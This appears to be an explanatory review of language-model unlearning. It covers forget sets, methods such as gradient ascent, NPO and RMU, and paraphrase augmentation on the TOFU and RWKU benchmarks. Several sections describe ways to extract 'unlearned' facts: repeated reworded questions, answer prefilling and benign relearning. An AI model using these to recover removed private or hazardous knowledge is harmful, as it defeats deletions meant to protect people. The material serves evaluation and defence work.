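# Widening the forget set in language model unlearning: paraphrases, question formats, translations and synthetic text

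## What is a forget set, and why does its wording matter?

Machine unlearning is the further training or editing of a model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Researchers apply it to large language models because these models learn things in training that someone may later want removed, such as private details about people, copyrighted books, and technical material that could help a person build a weapon. European data-protection law also gives people a right to have their data erased. Deleting the data and retraining a large model from the start is far too expensive to do on demand, so unlearning serves as a cheaper substitute. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) states that the model should behave after unlearning as if the unwanted examples had never been in its training data.

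In an invented example, a model has learned that the novelist Mara Ilves was born in Tartu, and its developer wants to remove this fact, called the target fact. To do so, the developer writes text that expresses it, such as the question "Where was Mara Ilves born?" with the answer "Tartu". Such examples of unwanted knowledge make up the forget set. The developer also needs a retain set, which is text used to preserve the model's other knowledge and behaviour, such as questions about other Estonian novelists or ordinary encyclopedia articles.

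Papers differ on how similar the retain set should be to the forget set. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which deals with hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity, settled on general Wikipedia text because retain text too similar to the forget set tended to restore the unwanted knowledge. When removing facts about famous people, *RepSelect* (2026) instead uses passages about other famous people, matched in style and topic.

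Most methods then train the model on a weighted sum of two terms:

L = L(forget) + α × L(retain)

A loss is a number that training reduces. The forget term falls as the model moves away from the answers in the forget set, and the retain term falls as the model keeps its old behaviour on the retain set. The constant α sets the weight of the retain term relative to the forget term. If α is too small, the model loses much more than Mara Ilves's birthplace, and if it is too large, the model still answers "Tartu". For the retain term, developers commonly use the ordinary next-word prediction loss or a measure of how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's.

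Both terms are averages over pieces of text. The developer wants to remove a fact, but the training uses only particular strings of words, and the formula does not include the other ways of asking where Mara Ilves was born.

### What the common methods do to a forget example

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so it makes "Tartu" less probable after "Where was Mara Ilves born?" instead of more probable. It has no natural stopping point. Zhang and colleagues show in a simplified model that the updates stay roughly as strong even after the model has stopped predicting the answer, and in their experiments models trained this way soon produced gibberish. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) still counts gradient ascent among the most widely adopted unlearning methods.

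GradDiff, short for gradient difference, adds a retain term to gradient ascent. It lowers the probability of "Tartu" in the same way, but each step also trains the model to keep predicting the retain text correctly.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) pushes the model in the same direction as gradient ascent, but the push weakens as the model forgets. The loss on this example is (2/β) × log(1 + r^β), where β is a positive constant and r is the probability that the model now gives to "Tartu" divided by the probability that the original model gave it. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start, r and the multiplier are both 1, so the two methods are identical. With β set to 1, the multiplier falls to 0.18 when "Tartu" has a tenth of its original probability, and it approaches zero as that probability falls further. Examples that the model has already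 forgotten therefore do little further damage.

Refusal training teaches the model a replacement answer. The developer pairs "Where was Mara Ilves born?" with "I don't know" and trains on that pair in the normal way, which leaves less probability for the true answer, "Tartu". A similar method uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, with the refusal as the better answer and the true one as the worse.

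Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes RMU as pushing the activations for forget text towards a random vector while keeping those for retain text close to the original model's. When the model processes text about Mara Ilves, its later layers should then receive little usable information.

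### Two test beds

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Researchers first train a model on all the pairs, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the model can only have learned about them from these pairs. Researchers can therefore train a second model on only the remaining pairs to see how a model would behave if it had perfectly forgotten the removed authors.

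That second model matters because a method can forget too much as well as too little. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU, with 27 tuning trials each. On its forgetting score, where higher means less knowledge, a model that had never seen the forget set got 0.31. GradDiff went well past that, to 0.97, while plain refusal training reached only 0.08. NPO got 0.52 and RMU got 0.47. Minimizing knowledge of the forget set is therefore a poor goal on its own.

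*RWKU*, the Real-World Knowledge Unlearning benchmark (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), uses 200 of the most famous people, including Stephen King, whom a model already learned about in its original training. Nobody can list all the documents from which the model learned about King, or their wordings, so the benchmark's standard setting supplies only the person's name. The unlearning methods then train on passages that the model itself generates.

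RWKU is more useful than TOFU for studying wording because its questions about each person take many forms. Of its 13,131 test questions, 3,268 are fill-in-the-blank and 2,879 are direct questions. The other 6,984 come in nine altered forms, including multiple choice, reverse questions (which describe the person and ask for the name) and questions in French, German and Spanish. Another 11,379 questions test neighbouring knowledge, which the model should keep. For example, a model that can no longer name the author of *The Shining* should still be able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film.

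The choice among these question types affects what a result means. *RepSelect* uses RWKU to test removing ten people at once. It reports its robustness results on the fill-in-the-blank questions, whose wording is closest to the passages used for unlearning. A good score on those questions is weaker evidence that unlearning also holds for questions phrased differently.

### The same fact in another format

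The first RWKU results already showed a gap. Jin and colleagues scored each reply by how much of the correct answer it contained, on a scale from 0 to 100. After refusal training, the score of a Llama 3 model on direct questions dropped from 76.4 to 13.4, which looks like successful unlearning. On fill-in-the-blank questions it only dropped from 85.9 to 72.7. (On a smaller model, Phi-3 Mini, refusal training had almost no effect on either.)

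Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, took up this gap directly. They began from RWKU's people and procedure and measured the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, before and after unlearning. They then built a benchmark called ORT, for out-of-distribution robustness test, which puts four formats to the model, both for knowledge it should lose and for knowledge it should keep. In one of these formats the model has to spell its answer out character by character. Their results for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, on facts it should have lost, were as follows, with the relative fall in brackets:

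| Question type | Before unlearning | After refusal training | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 46.1% | 19.3% (down 58%) | 26.5% (down 42%) |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 77.5% | 51.1% (down 34%) | 39.5% (down 49%) |
| Multiple choice | 71.5% | 67.4% (down 6%) | 57.2% (down 20%) |
| Spelled-out answer | 42.5% | 34.3% (down 19%) | 36.3% (down 15%) |

Refusal training used question-answer pairs and works best on direct questions. Its effect shrinks by almost half on fill-in-the-blank questions and nearly disappears on multiple choice. Gradient ascent used running text, so its effect carries over well between direct and fill-in-the-blank questions, but it also loses much of its effect on multiple choice.

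Ye and colleagues explain the multiple-choice result by the form of the answer. Suppose gradient ascent has made "Tartu" improbable wherever Mara Ilves comes up, and someone asks whether she was born in (A) Tallinn, (B) Tartu or (C) Narva. The correct answer is "B", a letter whose probability the training did not lower. If the model still associates Ilves with Tartu, it can answer "B".

There is another possible explanation. A multiple-choice question prints the right answer in front of the model, and recognising an answer may be easier than recalling it, so a weakened memory could be enough. The spelling test helps to separate the two. It asks the same things as the direct questions and shows no options, yet gradient ascent reduced the probability of the correct answer by only 15%, against 42% when the model could answer normally. This favours the explanation from untrained tokens, at least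 for Llama 3. (A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a whole word, and a spelled-out "T-a-r-t-u" consists of different tokens from "Tartu".)

The results for Mistral 7B, the second model in the study, are less clear. Gradient ascent again had little effect on multiple choice, with a fall of 3%. The probability of spelled-out answers fell by 55%, but it also fell by 42% for facts the model was supposed to keep, so most of the drop looks like general damage to the model.

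On Llama 3, refusal training cut the probability of correct answers to direct questions by 58% for facts to be forgotten, but also by 48% for facts to be kept. The cuts were 34% and 29% for fill-in-the-blank questions, and 5.7% and 5.3% for multiple choice. Much of the apparent forgetting was the model refusing questions regardless of whom they were about. Gradient ascent was more selective, cutting the probability on direct questions by 42% for facts to be forgotten and 8% for facts to be kept.

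These are small open models, and a lower probability is only an indirect sign of what a user would see. But the weakness also appears with much smaller changes than a switch to multiple choice. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which paraphrasing the test inputs could raise an "unlearned" model's score tenfold.

### Leakage and the worst case

Leakage means that the model still reveals a target fact after unlearning. Researchers usually report it as an average over test questions. This suits a user who asks once, in a typical way, but it understates leakage when the user is trying to extract the fact. Ye and colleagues consider an attacker who cannot see inside the model and uses no special software, but who can type ordinary questions in any format and try again when one fails.

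Worst-case leakage is the better measure for that situation. It is the share of target facts that the model reveals in reply to at least one of several test questions about them, and it can be far higher than the average. Suppose a tester has fifteen questions about Mara Ilves's birthplace, and each has a 5% chance of drawing out "Tartu". If the questions are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. To bring that down to 5%, the developer would have to reduce the chance for each question to about 0.3%.

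Results on real questions about the same fact are correlated, which lowers the 54%. A model that has lost the fact will fail all fifteen questions, while one that has kept it may answer many of them. If unlearning completely removes 90% of the target facts, and any one question about the remaining 10% succeeds half the time, the average is still 5%, but worst-case leakage over fifteen questions is only about 10%, because every leak comes from the same 10% of facts. The same average is therefore compatible with very different worst cases, and the only way to know which one applies is to ask several questions about each fact and count the facts that at least one question recovers.

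### Many expressions of one fact

If unlearning with one wording of a fact mainly suppresses that wording, the developer can add other wordings to the forget set. A variant is any added text that expresses a target fact, and forget-set augmentation means adding variants to the forget set before or during unlearning. For the fact that Mara Ilves was born in Tartu, the developer might add a paraphrase ("Tartu is the birthplace of the novelist Mara Ilves"), a reverse question ("Which novelist was born in Tartu?"), a multiple-choice version, an Estonian translation ("Kus sündis Mara Ilves?") and a short made-up magazine profile that mentions her birthplace.

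The loss keeps its form, with the forget term now averaged over facts and, within each fact, over its variants. Any of the methods above can use this term, though refusal training needs variants that contain a question the model can refuse to answer. NPO's multiplier shrinks for variants that the model no longer completes correctly, so training concentrates on those it still completes correctly.

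Ye and colleagues doubt that training on particular forms can be enough, since the possible forms are endless. They propose editing the model's weights directly instead, with a method called Rank-One Concept Redirection. Developers who augment the forget set hope that, after training on enough variants, the model will also stop giving the answer in forms it was never trained on. They can test this with a held-out type, which is a question type or language that they leave out of the forget set and use only for testing. If the forget set for Mara Ilves contains paraphrases and reverse questions but no multiple choice, the multiple-choice score shows whether the forgetting has spread to that format.

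## How are variants written, checked and used in training?

A developer who wants a model to forget Mara Ilves's birthplace may start from a document instead of a ready-made question. Suppose it is a short biography: "Mara Ilves was born in Tartu and studied at its university. Her first novel won a national prize." The developer first has to separate its three facts. Otherwise the generator, the language model that writes the variants, may write ten questions about the prize and none about the birthplace.

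### Splitting a document into facts

In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) automated this step with a framework called LUCID. They use it only to audit models after unlearning, but the same steps can produce a forget set. LUCID first works out which words refer to the same person or thing, so that "her first novel" becomes Mara Ilves's first novel. A language model trained for the purpose then converts each statement into a triple of two things and the relation between them, such as (Mara Ilves, place of birth, Tartu). The triples form a knowledge graph, where each link is one fact.

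LUCID builds a second graph from the retain set and deletes every triple that appears in both graphs. If the retain set includes an article about the University of Tartu that lists Ilves among its graduates, LUCID deletes the fact that she studied there. This prevents the forget and retain terms from training the model in opposite directions on the same fact.

Jiang and colleagues found a large overlap when they applied LUCID to MUSE, an unlearning benchmark that uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. They extracted 24,763 facts from the news articles to be forgotten and 41,123 from the books, and about a third of each also appeared in the retain set. Removing the shared facts from the news audit cut the number of test questions from 126,224 to 69,609. It also cut the number of answers counted as failed forgetting by more than 70%, so most of the apparent failures concerned facts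 the models were supposed to keep.

A list of facts also shows how much a set of questions leaves out. MUSE's own test has 100 questions, which cover 0.8% of the extracted news facts and 7.1% of the book facts. On the books, gradient ascent with a retain term reduced the number of remembered answers by 76% on MUSE's questions (from 25 to 6), but by only 26% on LUCID's much larger set (from 4,729 to 3,490).

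Both steps make errors. The comparison with the retain set catches only identical triples, so it would miss a retain document that calls Ilves "a native of Tartu" if the software recorded the relation under another name. Jiang and colleagues checked the facts from 100 passages of each corpus by hand and found that 76% of the news triples and 61% of the book triples matched the text. A wrong triple wastes a question in an audit, but in a forget set it would train the model against something the document never stated, so a developer needs a stricter check than an auditor does.

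### Writing the variants

For each remaining fact, LUCID gives the generator (here DeepSeek-V3) both the triple and the passage it came from. The prompt requires each question to be answerable from the passage alone, have only one answer, and test the relation in the triple. This produced about four questions per fact. Supplying the passage seems to repair some extraction errors, since 91% of the news answers and 84% of the book answers agreed with the source.

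A question can also refer to the passage it was written from. One example question in the LUCID paper asks who the new head of the CBI is "according to the excerpt", although the model under test is given no excerpt and no ordinary user would phrase a question this way.

A generator might turn the triple about Mara Ilves's birthplace into the question "Which city is the novelist Mara Ilves originally from, by birth?" with the answer "Tartu". This is a good variant because the wording is new, the fact and the answer are the same, and the model can only answer from memory. Gradient ascent on this pair makes "Tartu" less probable after a second wording of the question.

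Another candidate is "Where did Mara Ilves study?", again with the answer "Tartu". Despite the similar wording, it asks about a different fact, her education, which the retain set states. Gradient ascent on this variant lowers the probability of a correct answer that the developer wanted to keep, and refusal training teaches the model to decline the question. Many such variants would cause over-forgetting, the loss of knowledge that the developer meant to preserve.

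A third candidate, "In which city was the Tartu-born novelist Mara Ilves born?", contains the answer. A model with no information about Ilves can copy "Tartu" from the question, so training against that answer mostly damages the model's ability to use information in its prompt. This is a particular problem for NPO, because the answer stays probable for as long as the model can copy it. The bad variant therefore keeps its full multiplier after the good variants' multipliers have fallen.

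Such mistakes also occur in published work. In *Recover-to-Forget*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give "Paris is the capital of which country?" as a paraphrase of "What is the capital of France?". It is a reverse question that contains the original answer, "Paris", and its correct answer is "France". It could still be useful with "France" as its target, but their algorithm attaches the same target to every paraphrase.

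### Filtering and choosing a target

Liu and colleagues filter paraphrases by cosine similarity. A separate model converts each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers), and the similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A minimum similarity removes paraphrases that have changed subject. A developer can also set a maximum to remove near-duplicates, which give extra weight to wording already in the forget set.

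This filter is poorly suited to catching the two bad variants above. "Where did Mara Ilves study?" differs very little from the original question, and the question that gives the answer away differs even less. A text search can catch the second variant by rejecting any open question that contains its own answer. To catch a change in meaning, a developer can have another model answer the variant using only the source sentence about the birthplace, and discard the variant if that sentence does not settle the answer.

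Each surviving variant needs a training target suited to both the question type and the unlearning method. For gradient ascent and NPO, the target is the true answer in the form the question calls for: "Tartu" for a paraphrase, "Mara Ilves" for a reverse question, or "B" for a multiple-choice question with Tartu as its second option. For refusal training, the target is always "I don't know". RMU needs only the text. Long passages need an extra decision, because gradient ascent over a whole magazine profile makes every word in it less probable, including those unrelated to Tartu.

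### The augmented loss

With N target facts and Kᵢ variants of fact i, counting the original wording as one of them, the forget term becomes:

L(forget) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Kᵢ) Σₖ ℓ(xᵢₖ, yᵢₖ)

Here xᵢₖ is the k-th variant of fact i, yᵢₖ is its target, and ℓ is the loss of whichever unlearning method the developer chose. The inner average gives each fact the same weight however many variants it has. If the developer pools all the variants instead, a birthplace with nine variants gets nine times the weight of a prize with one.

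Pooling also increases the amount of training. With three times as many examples, each pass through the data takes three times as many steps, so any improvement could come from the extra steps instead of the new wordings. Training on the augmented and plain forget sets for the same number of steps removes this problem. One way to do this is to draw a single variant of each fact at random whenever that fact comes up, which on average gives the same loss as the formula.

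### Adding paraphrases to the forget set

An early method that depended on variants was ULD, short for Unlearning from Logit Difference, which Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, published in June 2024. ULD leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small assistant model to do the opposite of unlearning. The assistant learns the forget set by heart and learns to have no preference among next words on the retain set. When a user asks a question, the system computes:

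final scores = original model's scores − α × assistant's scores

A model computes these scores, called logits, for every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. If someone asks where Mara Ilves was born, both models give "Tartu" a high score, and the subtraction removes most of it. For a question about another novelist, the assistant gives every token the same score, so subtracting its scores doesn't change the probabilities.

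This design depends heavily on wording. If the assistant recognises only "Where was Mara Ilves born?", its scores for a reworded question are useless and the original model answers as before. Ji and colleagues therefore told GPT-3.5 to paraphrase each TOFU question and answer twice without changing the meaning, and added the paraphrases to the forget set. This increased the forget set for the 10% version of TOFU from 400 to 1,200 examples.

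They also had GPT-3.5 write two false answers to each forget question, such as "Narva", and added these to the retain data. Most methods would then train the model to keep or repeat falsehoods. ULD instead trains the assistant to have no preference where the answer is false, so it learns the true answer rather than a habit of answering any question of that form.

Ji and colleagues tested each addition separately on the 10% version of TOFU:

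| Added to the training data | Forget quality | Overlap with true answers on the forget set | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10⁻⁷ | 13.7 | 0.53 |
| False answers only | 10⁻⁹ | 43.8 | 0.63 |
| Paraphrases only | 0.51 | 12.7 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.52 | 42.4 | 0.62 |
| *Model that never saw the forget set* | 1.0 | 39.8 | 0.62 |

Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set. A value near zero is strong evidence that the two models differ. The paraphrases produce almost all of the rise in forget quality. Used alone, however, they leave the unlearned model with answers that overlap with the truth far less than those of a model that never learned the facts. Ji and colleagues elsewhere treat such low overlap as a sign of nonsensical output. Adding the false answers corrects the low overlap and restores utility.

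The jump in forget quality from 10⁻⁷ to 0.51 should be interpreted with care because the data ULD adds to training resembles the test material. ULD trains on paraphrased correct answers, and the test compares the probability of a paraphrased correct answer with the probabilities of several wrong ones. The test also keeps the original wording of each question, so the result is little evidence of whether the model still answers "Tartu" when a user rewords the question.

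The same data made other methods worse. With both additions, NPO's forget quality fell from 0.07 to 0.0001 and its utility from 0.32 to 0.08. The utility of gradient ascent and DPO, already close to zero, fell to exactly zero. Ji and colleagues blame the instability of these methods, which three times as many forget examples would make worse. The false answers are another likely cause. These runs used a retain term that keeps the model's predictions near the original ones. Because each false answer is paired with a forget question, the term also preserves the original answer to that question, such as "Tartu" for "Where was Mara Ilves born?" These runs don't show what paraphrases alone do to NPO, because Ji and colleagues added the paraphrases and the false answers together.

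ULD, an earlier method, used GPT-3.5 to generate paraphrases for unlearning in Llama 2. Later researchers kept using paraphrases, but some deliberately varied their sentence structure, which they call syntactic diversification. BiForget covers cases where the developer has no document to paraphrase. Other researchers changed how training uses the variants.

### Averaging several views of one request

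Recover-to-Forget (R2F), from December 2025, uses variants to estimate a single update. Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid computing the full gradient of a large model, meaning the direction in which to change each of its billions of weights. The algorithm handles one request at a time:

1. A paraphrasing model writes five versions of the question, called views, and the similarity filter checks them.
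2. For each view, the algorithm computes a gradient only for a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter. The target is a replacement such as a wrong answer.
3. It averages the five small gradients.
4. A decoder network converts this average into an estimate of the full gradient. The decoder learned the conversion from 1,000 examples on a smaller model, where computing both kinds of gradient is affordable.
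5. The algorithm changes the large model's weights by one step in the estimated direction.

The average of several gradients is the gradient of the average loss, so the third step uses the gradient of the augmented loss for a single fact with five variants. Averaging before the update also keeps the number of updates the same as views are added, which makes the comparison fairer than one between a small and a large forget set.

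Two of the baselines leave out the decoder and differ only in the number of views, so comparing them shows the effect of the variants. On RWKU, the seven-billion-parameter Mistral model stopped giving the original answer to 68.2% of target prompts with one view and 74.9% with five. The gains on the three other benchmarks were between 5.8 and 7.3 percentage points. Performance on unrelated tasks fell by at most half a point. The complete R2F method reached 89.3% on RWKU, so the decoder contributed about twice as much as the additional views. In a separate test, success rose almost steadily as the number of views increased from one to eight.

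Liu and colleagues describe WMDP as memorised sentence pairs from Wikipedia and MUSE as simulated personal information. Neither description fits the benchmark of that name, so it is unclear what those two results measure. The RWKU result is easier to interpret, but it is a success rate on the target prompts, not on held-out types.

### Paraphrases as positive pairs

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, January 2026) uses paraphrases to change the model's internal activations. Its method, CLReg, adds a third term to the usual forget and retain terms. Before training, a Llama 3.1 model writes five paraphrases of each TOFU question, under instructions to keep all names, numbers and dates. The answers are not paraphrased.

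At each training step, CLReg draws one of the five paraphrases at random. It averages the last layer's activations over the original example to get a vector a, and does the same for the paraphrased example to get a vector p. It also randomly sets some of the activations to zero, a technique called dropout, so that the two vectors differ even where the texts are similar. A retain example supplies a third vector, n. The added loss for these three is:

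ℓ = −2τ log σ((s(a, p) − s(a, n)) / τ)

Here s is cosine similarity, σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss changes. The loss falls when a is closer to p than to n, so each step moves the representation of "Where was Mara Ilves born?" towards that of its paraphrase and away from the retain text. This is a contrastive loss, in which the original and its paraphrase form a positive pair.

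The forget term still uses the original wording, so CLReg never directly trains the model not to answer "Tartu" when the question is paraphrased. If the two wordings share a representation, forgetting could spread from the original to the paraphrase. But Tang and Khanna mainly intend CLReg to separate the knowledge to be forgotten from the knowledge to be retained, so that removing the first does less harm to the second.

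Tang and Khanna report gains on a score that combines forgetting and utility. With SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, the score on TOFU rose from 0.713 to 0.787 for a three-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.774 to 0.813 for an eight-billion-parameter one. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the paraphrases. The MUSE runs used no paraphrases, so the two vectors in each pair came from the same passage and differed only by dropout, yet the score on the news articles still rose from 0.461 to 0.572. The ablations vary the form of the loss, the layer and the number of retain examples, but none removes the paraphrases from the TOFU runs.

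One of their experiments shows why methods should be compared after the same number of training passes. Ordinary SimNPO scored 0.688 after ten passes through the data. Training for five passes with only the contrastive and retain terms, then ten with ordinary SimNPO, raised the score to 0.771. But fifteen passes of ordinary SimNPO reached 0.734, so more than half of the apparent gain came from training for longer.

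The combined score also does not penalise broken output. A classifier estimated how likely answers to forget questions were to be clean text, and the average probability fell from 0.87 to 0.59 with CLReg at its default strength. At three-tenths of that strength, the average was 0.89 and the combined score still rose from 0.688 to 0.766.

### Using different generators for training and testing

A test is too easy if its paraphrases come from the same generator as the training paraphrases, although rerunning that generator is the simplest way to get new ones. If the generator often starts questions with "Could you tell me", the model may learn to withhold "Tartu" after that opening and then pass a test whose questions start the same way. A short question also has only a few natural rephrasings, so some test questions may be copies of training ones.

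If the same generator writes the training and test variants, its errors will also appear in both. If it confuses birthplace with place of study, for example, a model that has forgotten the wrong fact will score well on the test.

Liu and colleagues test R2F for relearning, the return of forgotten facts after further training, by training the unlearned model on paraphrases of the target questions and then asking the original questions again. When unlearning used one view, 38.9% of the RWKU answers came back, compared with 30.3% when it used five. The paraphrases in this test come from the same procedure as those used for unlearning, so the five-view model's advantage may be limited to a familiar style of question.

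Using separate generators for the training and test data removes the most direct overlap, although two language models trained on similar text may still paraphrase alike. A developer can also check the training and test sets for near-duplicates. Writing the test questions from the source document, as LUCID does, instead of from the training questions keeps them from copying the wording of the forget set.

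## How much do paraphrases reduce leakage?

Forget sets often ask about many facts in nearly the same words. In TOFU, the question about an author's identity usually begins "What is the full name of the author born in", followed by a place and a date. The answers also follow a pattern, such as "The full name of the fictitious author born in … is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti". The model needs to forget only the name at the end. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that unlearning on such uniform data mainly suppresses the pattern and leaves the model's knowledge of the name largely intact, and that paraphrasing the questions corrects this.

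Yoon and colleagues started from relearning, in which further training restores forgotten facts. This can happen even when the training text is harmless and does not state those facts. Researchers had attributed it to the text sharing a topic with the forgotten facts. The BLUR benchmark, for example, ranked relearning texts by closeness to the forgotten topic and reported that closer texts restored more. Yoon and colleagues noticed that BLUR's texts differed in length, so one pass through them meant different numbers of training steps. When they gave every text the same number of steps and recorded its best result, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as passages about Harry.

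They then used TOFU to separate the effect of topic from that of sentence form. They took a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had learned all 200 authors, unlearned ten of them, and trained it further, either on other questions about those ten (such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born) or on full-name questions about authors in the retain set. An author counted as recovered only if the model's reply contained the exact full name. In one comparison, the questions about the same ten authors restored no names in 47 steps, while full-name questions about other authors restored 80% of them in 23 steps. A model that had never seen the ten authors produced none of their names after either kind of training, so the restored names came from knowledge that unlearning had not removed.

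The pattern held for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. SCRUB alternates between moving the model away from its original predictions on the forget set and keeping it close to them on the retain set. However, the two relearning sets differ in more than sentence form. The full-name questions also train the model to name an author from a place and a date, which is the task in the test, while the questions about the same authors supply the name and ask for something else.

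### Forgetting the sentence but not the name

To see what unlearning had changed, Yoon and colleagues divided each answer into keyword tokens, which make up the name, and template tokens, which make up the phrasing around it. They then computed:

loss ratio = average loss on template tokens / average loss on keyword tokens

The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so a higher loss means stronger suppression. Suppose the average loss is 8 on the template and 2 on the name, a ratio of 4. The typical template token then has a probability of about 0.0003, and the typical name token about 0.14. A ratio of 1 would mean that unlearning had suppressed both equally.

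With TOFU's original questions, the ratio rose steadily as unlearning went on. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to repetition. The questions and answers take the same form across authors, so training repeatedly makes the same phrasing less likely, while each name belongs to only one author. A model that can no longer begin the sentence never reaches the name, so it appears to have forgotten it. Questions about other authors' full names then teach it to begin the sentence again.

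A test that involves no relearning supports this account. Yoon and colleagues gave the model the question and the start of the answer, up to the word "is", so that it only had to supply the name. It did so about 90% of the time throughout unlearning, even when it rarely answered the question unaided. Anyone who can write the opening words of a model's reply could therefore extract most of the names.

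### Paraphrasing the questions

The remedy, syntactic diversification, rewrites the full-name questions in many different sentence structures before unlearning. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the answers stayed the same. One paraphrase begins "Someone born in Kuwait City on September 8, 1956" and asks for the name of this person, who later became an author. Yoon and colleagues discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning or were too similar to one another.

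To measure how alike two questions are, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, d, and divided by the length of the longer one:

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer string)

Identical strings score 1. The full-name questions about other authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the original forget questions and 0.22 to the paraphrased ones. The Lorem ipsum filler scored about 0.18 against the questions in BLUR's benchmarks, so 0.22 is close to no resemblance.

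When the model was unlearned with the paraphrased questions, it stopped giving the names after fewer unlearning steps, and the loss ratio settled near 1 instead of continuing to rise. Relearning also largely failed. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the paraphrased questions, no name returned during the later training, whereas 60% to 70% returned in similar tests on models unlearned with the original questions. Yoon and colleagues compared the two forget sets at the same number of unlearning steps, so a longer run does not explain the difference.

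Giving the model the start of the answer recovered 30% of the names after 25 steps and none at later checkpoints, the same as asking the plain question.

The unlearned model also kept more of its other knowledge. Each average below combines word overlap with the correct answer, the probability of the correct answer, and a comparison between the probabilities of true and false answers:

| Test questions | Original forget set | Paraphrased forget set |
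|---|---|---|
| Retain set, average | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Retain set, word overlap only | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Retain set, probability only | 0.004 | 0.060 |
| Real authors, average | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| World facts, average | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Yoon and colleagues attribute the gain to faster forgetting, since a model that needs fewer steps is damaged less. The template may also have a direct effect, because many answers about retained authors share its phrasing, and suppressing "The full name of the author is" would spoil those answers too. That would fit the table, where the gain is largest on the retain set and absent on world facts.

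### What the relearning test leaves open

The relearning result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the relearning questions kept TOFU's standard wording. According to Yoon and colleagues, training data restores names when it resembles the text used for unlearning. The full-name questions used for relearning resemble the original forget set but hardly resemble the paraphrased one. Their similarity to the paraphrased set is 0.22, about the same as the 0.23 between the original full-name questions and the other questions about the same authors, and training on those other questions restored no names. The attack was therefore better matched to the model unlearned on the original text than to the model unlearned on paraphrases.

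A fairer attack would rewrite the questions about other authors in the same new styles ("Someone born in Taipei on…") and train on those. Yoon and colleagues did not try this. It might be harder than before, since no single sentence form would match the whole forget set, but an attacker could use many forms too.

The test that supplies the start of the answer does not have this problem and is the best evidence that unlearning on paraphrases weakens the model's memory of the names themselves. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the result, because the model unlearned on the original questions did worse on the retain set but still produced most of the names when given the start of the answer.

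Even so, the experiment is narrow. It targets only names, and with ten authors in the forget set, a single name changes the success rate by about ten percentage points. The relearning comparison uses only gradient ascent, not NPO or SCRUB. The retain scores are also poor with either forget set: even after paraphrasing, the model gave the correct retained answer an average probability of only 0.06. A developer could not deploy either model, so the improvement from 0.16 to 0.31 only makes severe damage less severe. It does not show what paraphrases would do for a method that preserves the retain set well.

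Yoon and colleagues' other experiments mostly support the same diagnosis. Phi-1.5, a smaller model, also regained names from full-name questions about other authors. For Harry Potter, they used a Llama 2 model that had learned about the books in its original training and chose ten questions beginning "What is", such as one about Harry's birthday. Passages about Harry contained full or partial answers to five of the ten questions but restored little. Questions of the same form about other fictional worlds, such as one about Frodo Baggins's birthday, returned some scores to their original level or higher.

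In an experiment based on WMDP, Yoon and colleagues made a model unlearn scientific text about the enzyme ACE, then trained it on two kinds of nonsense. One kept the original sentences but replaced the words that would answer the test questions, as in "Both caravans contain a characteristic basilican motif". The other copied the form of the test questions. The altered sentences restored almost all of the unlearned knowledge after about 24 steps, much more than the nonsense questions did. Yoon and colleagues conclude that relearning depends on resemblance to the forget set and not to the test. But some of the altered sentences still mentioned ACE by name, so they resembled the forgotten text in topic as well as form.

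None of these experiments used a paraphrased forget set. The only further test of the remedy used Llama 3 8B instead of GPT-4o as the generator, and the resulting model resisted relearning almost as well. The method therefore does not depend on an expensive generator, at least for questions this simple.

### A test on real facts

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, tested paraphrases on facts that models already know from their original training. They used a dataset called Less Prominent Facts, or LPF (Lesser-Known Facts, or LKF, in an earlier version of the paper). Its forget set has 100 questions about five historical events: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, the Cod Wars, the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa and the Battle of Talas. One question is "Who was the first person executed in the Salem Witch Trials?", and the answer is "Bridget Bishop". The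 retain set has 400 questions for training and 100 for testing, all about related events such as the Apollo missions and other volcanic eruptions.

The answers are short and hard to guess, which matters for worst-case leakage because a single lucky guess would count as a leak. TOFU, by contrast, contains many yes-or-no questions, and a model that guessed at random on fifteen versions of such a question would almost certainly be right at least once.

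Singh and colleagues used three small language models to write fifteen test paraphrases of each LPF question. They gave the unlearned model each paraphrase both alone and after three example questions from the retain set. A fact counted as leaked if Gemini 2.5 Flash judged any of the replies correct. Six people reviewed a sample of these verdicts and largely agreed with them. Judging with a newer version of Gemini changed the results by at most one percentage point.

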